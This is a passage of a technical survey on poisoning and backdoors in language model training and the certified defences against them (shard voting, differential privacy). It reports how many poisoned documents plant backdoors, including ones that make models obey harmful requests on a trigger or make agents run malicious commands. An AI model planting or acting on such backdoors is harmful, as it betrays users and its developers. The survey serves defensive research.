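This does not contradict the filter's dimension-free rate, because the two results use different measures of spread. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the radius of the honest data, while the filter's bound uses the operator norm, the variance in the most variable direction. In the hard case above, the honest vectors vary in only one direction. If the odd user is honest, the standard deviation in that direction is about 63,000, and multiplying by √η gives a filter bound of about 2,000, which is consistent with a minimum error of 1,000.

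If the variance of the honest gradients were spread over more directions, the same radius would allow a much smaller error. In the next table, the typical distance from the mean stays at one million and only the effective rank changes. The filter bounds omit constant factors.

| Effective rank | Standard deviation in the most variable direction | Filter bound at η = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316,000 | 10,000 |
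| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 0.03 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two reasons to expect large disagreement in language data. People complete the same sentence differently, for example when asked to name the greatest tennis player. Each user also supplies little data relative to the size of the model, so gradients from different users differ by chance even when the users agree.

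The argument from scarce data, however, supports the radius of √d only if the variance is equal in every direction, as in the last row of the table, where the filter works best. Real differences between users probably fall between the table's extremes. SpectralKrum relies on honest updates having low-dimensional structure, which would put them closer to the top of the table.

The number of gradients in a step also limits the effective rank of the sample. A thousand gradients can vary around their mean in at most 999 directions, so their effective rank cannot exceed 999, even if the distribution they come from has a much higher rank. A server with a thousand users therefore cannot reach the last two rows. To reach the last row, it would need about 10¹⁵ users in one step, by the sample requirement from the previous section. A malicious user can always send a vector of ordinary length in a harmful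 direction, and with a thousand users, one such vector moves the average by a thousandth of its length.

For a real training run, the relevant quantity is the operator norm of the honest gradients present in each step. It accounts for how much the filter gains when those gradients differ in many directions, which the radius alone does not, and for how few gradients each step contains, which the operator norm of the full distribution does not. For n gradients at a typical distance Δ from their mean, the corresponding standard deviation is between about Δ/√n and Δ. With 512 gradients and 1% corruption, the filter's bound is between about 0.4% and 10% of Δ.

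Ordinary sampling error is often larger, at about 4% of Δ for 512 gradients. But that error changes direction at random from step to step and partly cancels out, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every time.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues report proofs that learning can withstand poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. Averaging within each user's data then makes the honest gradients nearly identical. They consider these conditions unrealistic for large models, whose training text comes from many different people.

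They support their premise that secure training is no easier than secure averaging by pointing out that fitting one vector to users' vectors by least squares is the same as finding the mean. A method that could secure every learning task would therefore also have to secure averaging. This rules out a universal method, but it does not prove that training a language model is one of the hard tasks.

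### Linear models with many parameters

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a more drastic failure for linear regression and for logistic regression, its counterpart for yes-or-no labels. With H honest examples and k poisoned ones, the attacker can choose any model and make training stop there if

d ≥ 169 (H/k)².

The limit is 1.69 million parameters when there are 100 honest examples for each poisoned one. The theorem covers two aggregators, the geometric median and the clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them.

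In these models, the gradient from one example is a multiple of its feature vector, the list of numbers that describes the example. The theorem assumes that honest feature vectors have no preferred direction, so each honest gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve the model. Hoang proves that if every honest gradient is scaled to length 1, their average has length at most 12/√d. The geometric median gives each gradient an equal pull, so H honest examples have a combined pull of at most about 12H/√d. The k poisoned examples can pull against them with a strength of k, which is certain to be enough once k reaches 13H/√d. The increase from 12 to 13 allows for chance variation in the honest sample. Squaring this condition gives the 169.

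The result holds with probability at least 1 − 2/d. It proves that training cannot leave the attacker's chosen model after reaching it, but does not prove that training will reach it.

The theorem also requires at least 6,272 × d × ln d honest examples. For 1.69 million parameters that is about 150 billion, along with 1.5 billion poisoned ones. For 7 billion parameters it is about 10¹⁵, over 160 times the number of tokens used to train Olmo 3.

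Hoang gives a variant for models with too many parameters to meet this requirement. The attacker then needs k ≥ 728√(H ln d) poisoned examples, where H is the number of honest examples and d is the number of parameters. For a linear model with 7 billion parameters and one honest example for each of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web pool, k is about 340 million, or 3.5% of H. With a trillion honest examples, the share would fall to 0.35%, because k grows only with the square root of H. With fewer than about 12 million honest examples, the formula is useless because it gives a k larger than H.

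The constants in the proof probably understate the attacker's power. In Hoang's experiments on synthetic data, the learner saw only some of the available features, starting with the most informative. Adding features first improved the model and then harmed it, until its error exceeded an untrained model's. Two malicious gradients out of 5,002 did serious damage to linear regression with a trimmed mean. At that ratio, the formula predicts that the attacker gains complete control only when the model has about a billion parameters. The best number of features fell as the number of malicious gradients rose.

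Linear classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing pictures showed the same pattern, and the largest models performed very poorly at 1% poisoning or less. Hiding features from the learner therefore worked as a defence, but it also removed information that would have helped without an attack.

Hoang's theorem and experiments cover only aggregators in the weak class, and Hoang leaves open whether the result extends to others. For linear regression with Gaussian features and exact labels, a short calculation suggests that it does not extend to the strong class. If the model is a distance t from the truth, the honest gradients have a mean of length t and a standard deviation of 1.41t in their most variable direction. At 1% corruption, the idealised algorithm from the previous section has an error of at most 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.41t. This is too small to cancel the mean honest gradient,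 so training cannot stop far from the truth. Hoang also assumes more honest examples than a strong aggregator needs.

Neural networks break several assumptions of the theorem. Their gradients are not simple multiples of the input, the directions of those gradients depend on the architecture and the training data, and an attacker may be unable to create an example with a particular gradient. Hoang suggests informally that for a classifier the threshold is multiplied by the number of classes, and expects the real threshold to be higher still. For a language model, the classes are the roughly 100,000 tokens it chooses between. If the constant of 169 also applied, the threshold at a ratio of 100 would rise from 1.7 million to about 170 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would reach its threshold only when about one example in 20 was poisoned.

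## Certificates against poisoned training data, and how many poisons an attack needs

A guarantee against poisoning has to cover at least as many poisoned examples as a real attack needs. For simple backdoors in language models, that number depends very little on the size of the model or its training set.

### How many documents plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100,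 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

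Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean data also made little difference when the model stayed the same.

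They showed this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the answer from English to German needed between 50 and 90 poisons to pass 80% success, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90.

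All these backdoors were simple, and later training could weaken them. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning on German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. To fine-tune this way, a developer would already have to know which behaviour to correct.

### Attacks that need more

A more complex backdoor needs many more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent run a malicious command. The backdoor had to survive all the clean training that turns a base model into an agent. They counted a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

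With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, the final agents ran the command on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, the rates were erratic: 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three sizes, each from a single training run.

When roughly 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, the more effective of two triggers had a success rate of 13% on the smallest model, 52% on the middle one and 93% on the largest. All three models trained on the same amount of text, with the same number and share of poisoned documents, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison.

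In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that attack success depended on the number of poisons, not their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 poisons produced a backdoor. Success also depends on which poisons are chosen, and *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports rates from 3% to 80% for equally large sets.

A known attack works with 250 poisoned documents, though 250 is not a universal threshold. A certificate that covers fewer than 250 documents does not rule out that attack.

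### Why a fixed count weakens guarantees stated as a share

If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, no valid guarantee for ordinary training can rule out that backdoor against an attacker who can insert that many. As a share of the training data, this limit falls as the dataset grows. It is 0.0035% for the smallest model above, and would be about 0.000007% for Olmo 3 7B if the same number works on its 6.08 trillion training tokens.

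An attacker who controls a fixed share of the training data also gains as the dataset grows. In Olmo 3's web pool of 9.7 billion documents, 0.1% is 9.7 million documents, about 39,000 times as many as the simple attack needs.

A bound on average error can be small even when a backdoor works, because inputs that contain the trigger contribute almost nothing to the average. With 250 poisons among 9.7 billion documents, for example, the √η rate for robust averaging gives an error of only about 0.00016 standard deviations. A useful guarantee against backdoors has to cover individual outputs and be stated in terms of the absolute number of poisons.

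### Certifying an answer by vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide a guarantee of this kind. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the training data into S shards. A hash, which is a fixed function of an example's content, decides which shard the example joins.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Sort the examples and fix the random seed, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
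3. Give each new input to all S models and return the answer with the most votes.
4. Compare the votes for the top two answers. If the leader is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, no k additions to or removals from the training data could have changed the answer.

The certificate holds because adding or removing an example changes only one shard, since every other example keeps the same hash. So k changes affect at most k models. At worst, each of those models switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. A lead of 2k + 1 votes is then still at least one. If 400 of 500 models give one answer and the other 100 agree on another, the lead is 300 and the certificate covers 149 changes.

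The proof assumes the attacker fully controls any model whose shard contains even one poison, so it does not depend on how the models work. It also does not depend on the parameter count P or the input dimension, and it assumes nothing about the clean data. The same certificate holds with zero failure probability whether the model trained on each shard is a linear classifier or has a trillion parameters.

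Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may join a different shard. The shards must also be completely separate. Levine and Feizi found that the image-processing code they were building on normalised every image with constants computed from the whole dataset. One poison could therefore have influenced every model, so they computed the constants separately for each shard. A language model's tokenizer or quality filter could cause the same leak if developers fit it to the whole corpus.

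The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger, provided the trigger would not work on models trained without poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). The defender does not have to know the trigger, because the vote produces a certificate for each input as it arrives. The defender does not need a clean dataset either, because the certificate covers every dataset within k changes of the training set, and that includes the clean one if the attacker made at most k changes.

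### The loss of accuracy

The method can certify at most about S/2 changes, so a larger certificate needs more shards, which leaves less training data for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for three image datasets. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

| Images | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
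|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Small colour photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

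Voting works well on digits, where even weak models tend to agree on the right answer and make different mistakes. On the harder tasks, adding shards made the certificate smaller because the models became so inaccurate that the top answer won only narrowly.

Most of this loss disappears if the models can share some trusted data. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of images, and only the labels need to be split among them. With 1,000 shards, accuracy on the photographs was 89% instead of 45%, and the median certificate covered 392 label changes.

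Other researchers have improved the voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each example in several models. A poison then reaches more models, but part of its influence is wasted because some of them were not voting for the leading answer. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, and its certificates hold only with a stated probability. A run-off election adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers.

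### From labels to generated text

A language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. If a poison changes the first token, the certificate for the second token no longer applies, because it was computed for a different beginning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, solve this by having all the models vote on each token and then continue from the winning one. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

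A passage is stable if the attacker cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful text instead. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since an answer can begin in many harmless ways.

Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and 9 choose "Sorry", 8 choose "I" and 3 choose "Sure". The lead is only one vote, so the stability certificate covers no changes. But "Sure" can win only by overtaking both other words. Three changes can raise "Sure" to 6 votes at most, which leaves 14 for the other two words, so one of them has at least 7. The validity certificate therefore covers three changes.

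Voting on every token is slow, because all the models have to finish one token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker also let the models vote on whole phrases, which reduces the number of rounds, but models that express the same idea in different words then split their votes.

Their largest experiment certified an agent's choice of software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on each shard. For the median test case, the certificate covered 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training set. This is the maximum possible with 500 models voting, so their votes were almost unanimous.

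The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Measuring how much the split reduced accuracy would instead require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running them in parallel on enough hardware could bring it back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of their computation and made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

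A second experiment used 20 shards of preference data, which are pairs of answers used to teach a model which kind of reply people prefer. With 20 votes, no certificate can cover more than nine changes. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which the first token had a certificate. The last column gives this percentage for validity, where the harmful token comes from the unsafe reply in the dataset.

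| Model | Stable, 1 change | Stable, 9 changes | Stable with run-off, 9 changes | Harmful token excluded, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 95% | 46% | 62% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 92% | 23% | 54% | 39% |

The certificates do not consistently weaken as the models grow, which fits the theorem, but three models from different developers are too few to establish a trend. The certified passages are short. With one change and plain voting, only about the first six tokens were stable. The certificates against the harmful reply covered 20 to 25 tokens with one change and 8 or 9 tokens with nine changes.

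If the certificate covers 100 prompts together, the length rises to more than 20 tokens even with nine changes. The attack is harder because one set of poisons has to work on many prompts at once. This collective certificate gives less protection against an attacker who cares about only one prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase made the model mention a chosen subject, such as a company. It succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. No certificate covers this attack, because the poison reaches every shard. The vote may have helped partly because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisons. But each model also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and the shorter training alone could have weakened the backdoor.

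These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. If the original model already contains a backdoor, all 500 copies inherit it. They could then vote unanimously for the attacker's output, and that output would receive the largest possible certificate.

### What it would cost to certify pretraining

A certificate that covers 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes, so at least 501 models must train from scratch on separate shards of the corpus. The next table applies this to Olmo 3's 6.08 trillion tokens. Its last column gives the model size each shard could support at 20 tokens per parameter.

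| Votes for the top two answers | Shards needed | Tokens per shard | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 501 | 12.1 billion | 607 million |
| 80% and 20% | 835 | 7.3 billion | 364 million |
| 60% and 40% | 2,505 | 2.4 billion | 121 million |

Even in the best case, the developer would replace one model of 7 billion parameters with 501 models less than a tenth of its size. Training them would take less computation than training the original, since each model is smaller and together they would train on the corpus only once. Generating text would take more computation, because every token would pass through about 304 billion parameters, 43 times as many as in Olmo 3 7B.

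The main loss would be in ability, because voting corrects mistakes that the models make independently but cannot supply knowledge or skills that most of them lack. The developer could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on each shard for about the same total computation as the original, but each model would have fewer than two tokens per parameter to learn from.

A certificate needs more shards when it has to cover more changes. If the attacker edits 250 existing documents instead of adding 250 new ones, that counts as 500 changes and takes at least 1,001 shards. Covering 2,500 added documents takes at least 5,001 shards, each with about 1.2 billion tokens.

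In practice, the vote would probably withstand far more poisons than its certificate guarantees. The proof assumes that one poison is enough to control a model, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed to plant their backdoor even in a model with 600 million parameters, about the size in the first row. To overturn a unanimous vote of 501 models, an attacker would have to control 251 of them, which would take over 25,000 documents at more than 100 each. This estimate is based on one simple attack, so it is not a guarantee.

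A fixed poison count makes certification easier as datasets grow, because the number of shards stays at 501 and each shard gets more data. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens would provide about 200 billion per shard, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Each model would still train on only about 1/500 of the corpus.

### Whether any certificate could do much better

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on every possible defence. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs q clean examples to answer a particular question correctly. They conjecture that with n training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/q poisons. The intuition is that if one example in q is poisoned, a typical sample of q examples contains a poison.

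If the conjecture is true, voting is already close to optimal. Splitting n examples into shards of q gives n/q models, and when these mostly agree, the certificate covers up to half that many changes. Ghitu and Wicker's tool experiment fits this pattern: it split 50,000 examples into shards of 100 and certified against 249 changes. Its shards could be this small because the models had already learned language in pretraining. A model trained from scratch needs far more data, which is why the same method is so expensive for pretraining.

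The conjecture also implies that the way to improve certificates is to find learning methods that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training each model on altered copies of its images as well as the originals. On the small photographs, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the certificates roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled.

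They prove the conjecture for cases including pure memorisation, where the answer to each question is unrelated to the answers to the others. If there are q equally common questions, a learner needs about q examples before it is likely to have seen a particular one. The full dataset of n examples contains about n/q genuine examples of that question, so an attacker can match them with about n/q false ones. A few poisons may therefore be enough to corrupt a fact that appears in only a few documents, however large the rest of the corpus is.

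The evidence is weaker when many examples help to answer the same question. For normally distributed data, where Δ measures how close the competing answers are, Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about 1/Δ examples and that poisoning a share Δ of the data defeats any defence. These results match the conjecture only if 1/Δ examples are also enough, and a short calculation suggests they are not.

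Suppose the task is to decide whether the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is above or below zero, and the true mean is 0.01. Being right three times out of four takes about 4,500 clean examples, so n/q corresponds to a poisoned share of about 0.02%. But with enough data, the median gives the right answer until the attacker replaces about 0.4% of the examples. If the true mean is 0.001, the ratio between these two shares is ten times larger, so no constant factor can account for the gap. A defence designed for such a task can therefore do much better than voting over shards.

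The conjecture also concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate the threat from attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because poisons that make the model wrong on one input may not make it wrong on another. A backdoor attacker needs the model to fail only on inputs that contain the trigger, so this objection gives little reassurance about backdoors.

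## Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Voting over shards confines each poisoned example to one small model. Differential privacy instead trains a single model on the whole dataset, adding enough random noise during training that no one example can affect the model much. It was designed to stop a model from revealing its training data, but limiting each example's influence also limits an attacker who controls a few examples.

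### From one poison to many

A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of possible models,

Pr[training on the first dataset gives a model in the set] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on the second does] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. The privacy loss ε sets the largest factor by which one example can change the probability of an outcome, and δ allows a small change beyond that. The definition covers every set of models, including the set of all models with a particular backdoor.

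Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to k poisons by changing the clean dataset one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. If clean training produces the backdoor with probability p, then after k changes the probability is at most

e^(kε) p + δ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This extension to several examples is called group privacy. The next table applies it with VaultGemma's values, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. VaultGemma is a language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy (*VaultGemma*, 2025). For the table, clean training is assumed to produce the backdoor by chance once in a million runs.

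| Poisons (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Added by δ | Limit on the backdoor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 | vacuous (120%) |
| 13 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 | vacuous |
| 250 | 1.4 × 10²¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰⁶ | vacuous |

With 13 or more poisons, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing, not even an outcome that clean training could never produce. Keeping the probability below 1% against the 250 documents of the simple backdoor attack would require an ε of at most 0.037, even with δ set to zero.

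Ma and colleagues also tested attacks on two kinds of differentially private learner. The attacks worked once there were enough poisoned training examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows, so either better attacks exist or differential privacy protects more than anyone has proved.

The bound describes the range of models that training might produce, but a developer usually trains only one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) traces how later researchers adapted the idea to certify individual predictions. Suppose 99.9% of private training runs would give the same answer to a question. With ε = 2, three poisons can raise the chance of a different answer from 0.1% to at most 40%, so the original answer remains the most likely. With four poisons, the limit is 298%, which guarantees nothing because a probability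 cannot exceed 100%.

To establish the 99.9% figure with 99.9% confidence, a developer would need about 6,900 training runs without a single disagreement. This is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains tighter certificates by using the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of one fixed (ε, δ) pair. It also covers an attacker who alters both the training data and the test input. Its experiments use handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

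### Private gradient descent

The standard way to train a network privately is a modified form of gradient descent. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe it as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length if it is longer. That length can be called 1.
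3. Average the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise to every entry.
4. Update the model with the noisy average, and repeat.

A program called a privacy accountant then computes the total ε and δ from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the dataset. This guarantee does not depend on the parameter count P, because one example can shift the sum of the gradients by a distance of at most 1, and the noise along the direction of that shift has the same spread whatever P is.

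But the noise is added to all P entries of the gradient, so its length grows with √P. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 per entry before averaging, and a batch held about 518,000 sequences. With a billion parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 0.04, compared with at most 1 for the gradient. With the same settings, the noise would have a length of 0.1 for 7 billion parameters and 1.2 for a trillion. With the 512 sequences that Olmo 3 7B uses per step, the noise would be 100 times as long as the longest possible gradient, although ε would also be smaller. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and their size has to grow with √P to keep the noise at the same length.

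These figures also give a rough idea of how far poisons can push the model. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps. If its 13 trillion tokens filled about 12.7 billion sequences, training used each sequence about four times. A poison whose gradient always points the same way then contributes a total push of at most about 4, while the noise along that direction accumulates to a standard deviation of 0.614 × √100,000, or about 194. One poison's push is therefore small compared with the noise, but 250 poisons can push by about 1,000, or five standard deviations. With that push, an outcome that the noise alone would produce in one run in a million would occur in about 70% of runs.

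This calculation leaves out the honest gradients and the details of the optimiser, but it suggests that sharper accounting would not be enough to certify VaultGemma against 250 well-chosen poisons. More data would help, because with ten times as many sequences and the same batch size and number of steps, each poison would appear in a tenth as many batches, and 250 poisons would push by only half a standard deviation.

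### A lower bound that grows with the parameter count

Some of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a theorem about averaging one vector from each of N users, where every vector has d entries and lies within a distance Δ of the origin. For any private method, some input gives a mean squared error of at least order

s(ε, δ) × d Δ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴),

where s does not increase as ε and δ grow. For gradients, d is the parameter count P. With Δ again of order √d, the squared error is about d²/N² apart from the logarithms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires far fewer parameters than users, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

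The conclusion depends on what counts as accurate. With a trillion parameters and a billion users, d/N gives an error of 1,000, which, as in the poisoning example, is only a thousandth of a vector's maximum length. The logarithms that the estimate leaves out would also lower the proved minimum error by a factor of about 800. Even without privacy, sampling error would be √(d/N), or about 32, if each entry has a standard deviation of 1. The error from privacy exceeds sampling error once d is greater than N, but an average can still be useful well beyond that point.

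In practice, private pretraining seems to need a very large amount of data. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, even with a generous privacy budget of ε ≈ 10. If that ratio of one person per parameter held for larger models, a 7-billion-parameter model would need data from most of the world's population.

The estimates were based on language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, trained at 18 levels of noise. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private model typically needed 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. More computation eventually stopped helping. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at about 10²⁰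 operations and a model of 114 million parameters.

### Why fine-tuning suffers less

Developers can nevertheless fine-tune much larger models privately. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes Google's software for private training and reports that the company has used it to fine-tune models with several billion parameters.

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning gradients lie mostly in a few directions. Noise raises the loss only in directions where the model is sensitive to changes in its weights. If a model with 7 billion parameters were sensitive in only 1,000 directions, the size of the harmful noise would scale with √1,000 instead of √7,000,000,000, making it about 2,600 times smaller. The rest of the noise would change the weights but have little effect on the output. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) reviews results for convex problems where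 the error grows with the dimension and others where it does not. These results are compatible because a lower bound for the worst possible input does not rule out smaller errors in favourable cases.

Another reason is that the original model can already do most of what the task requires. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They then used it to generate articles on some of the same topics and checked the claims automatically. For topics in AI, 32.9% of claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. Private fine-tuning largely preserved the model's existing knowledge but added few new facts.

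El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, a gap that voting certificates for fine-tuned models share. With private pretraining, the limit on pretraining poisons still applies after a developer fine-tunes the model on separate data, because later computation that does not use the private data cannot weaken the guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property post-processing invariance.

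They also object to protecting single pieces of text instead of people. If someone repeats a secret five times and ε is 3, the combined factor is e¹⁵, or about 3 million. The guarantee weakens in the same way against an attacker who contributes many texts. Treating all of one user's data as a single unit would solve this, unless the attacker opens more accounts. But Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* notes that this approach requires much more noise, and that the problem gets worse as models grow.

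### The largest privately trained language models

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, still appears to be the largest openly available language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses it as its privately pretrained model.

It was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, a quarter more than training Olmo 3 7B, which has seven times as many parameters.

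The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, and an attacker's document can be much longer. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens, and a document of that length would occupy at least two sequences. Seven copies would occupy at least 14. The bound above becomes vacuous for every outcome at 13 sequences, so a single document could make the guarantee vacuous. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says that user-level privacy would be better where data can be matched to users.

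The next table compares VaultGemma with two non-private models, its counterpart Gemma 3 1B and the largest version of GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters). The first three rows give benchmark scores from Google's technical report, and the last two give the share of claims in generated articles that Ramesh and colleagues found to be correct.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
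| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that VaultGemma is about five years behind non-private models. The gap is largest on trivia, where an answer may depend on a few documents. The science result is also striking because Wikipedia's editors created the science articles after GPT-2's training data ended, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

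Newer training recipes could explain part of Gemma 3's lead. But Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, which used the same mixture of training data. Gemma 2 2B was correct in 49.4% of its claims about AI and 50.3% of its claims about science. It is twice as large as VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

The mechanism that protects against poisons also keeps the model from learning rare facts. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. Google prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, though every earlier non-private Gemma model had memorised some.

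Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it. They trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The group privacy bound allows a handful of poisons to change such a model completely, yet the model did not learn a fact from 900 appearances. An attacker can choose more effective examples than plain repetition, so the experiment does not show that the model is safe against 900 poisons. It suggests that private training resists crude poisoning far better than the bound guarantees, but also keeps the model from learning true statements that are just as rare.

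## Certificates obtained by adding noise to the input

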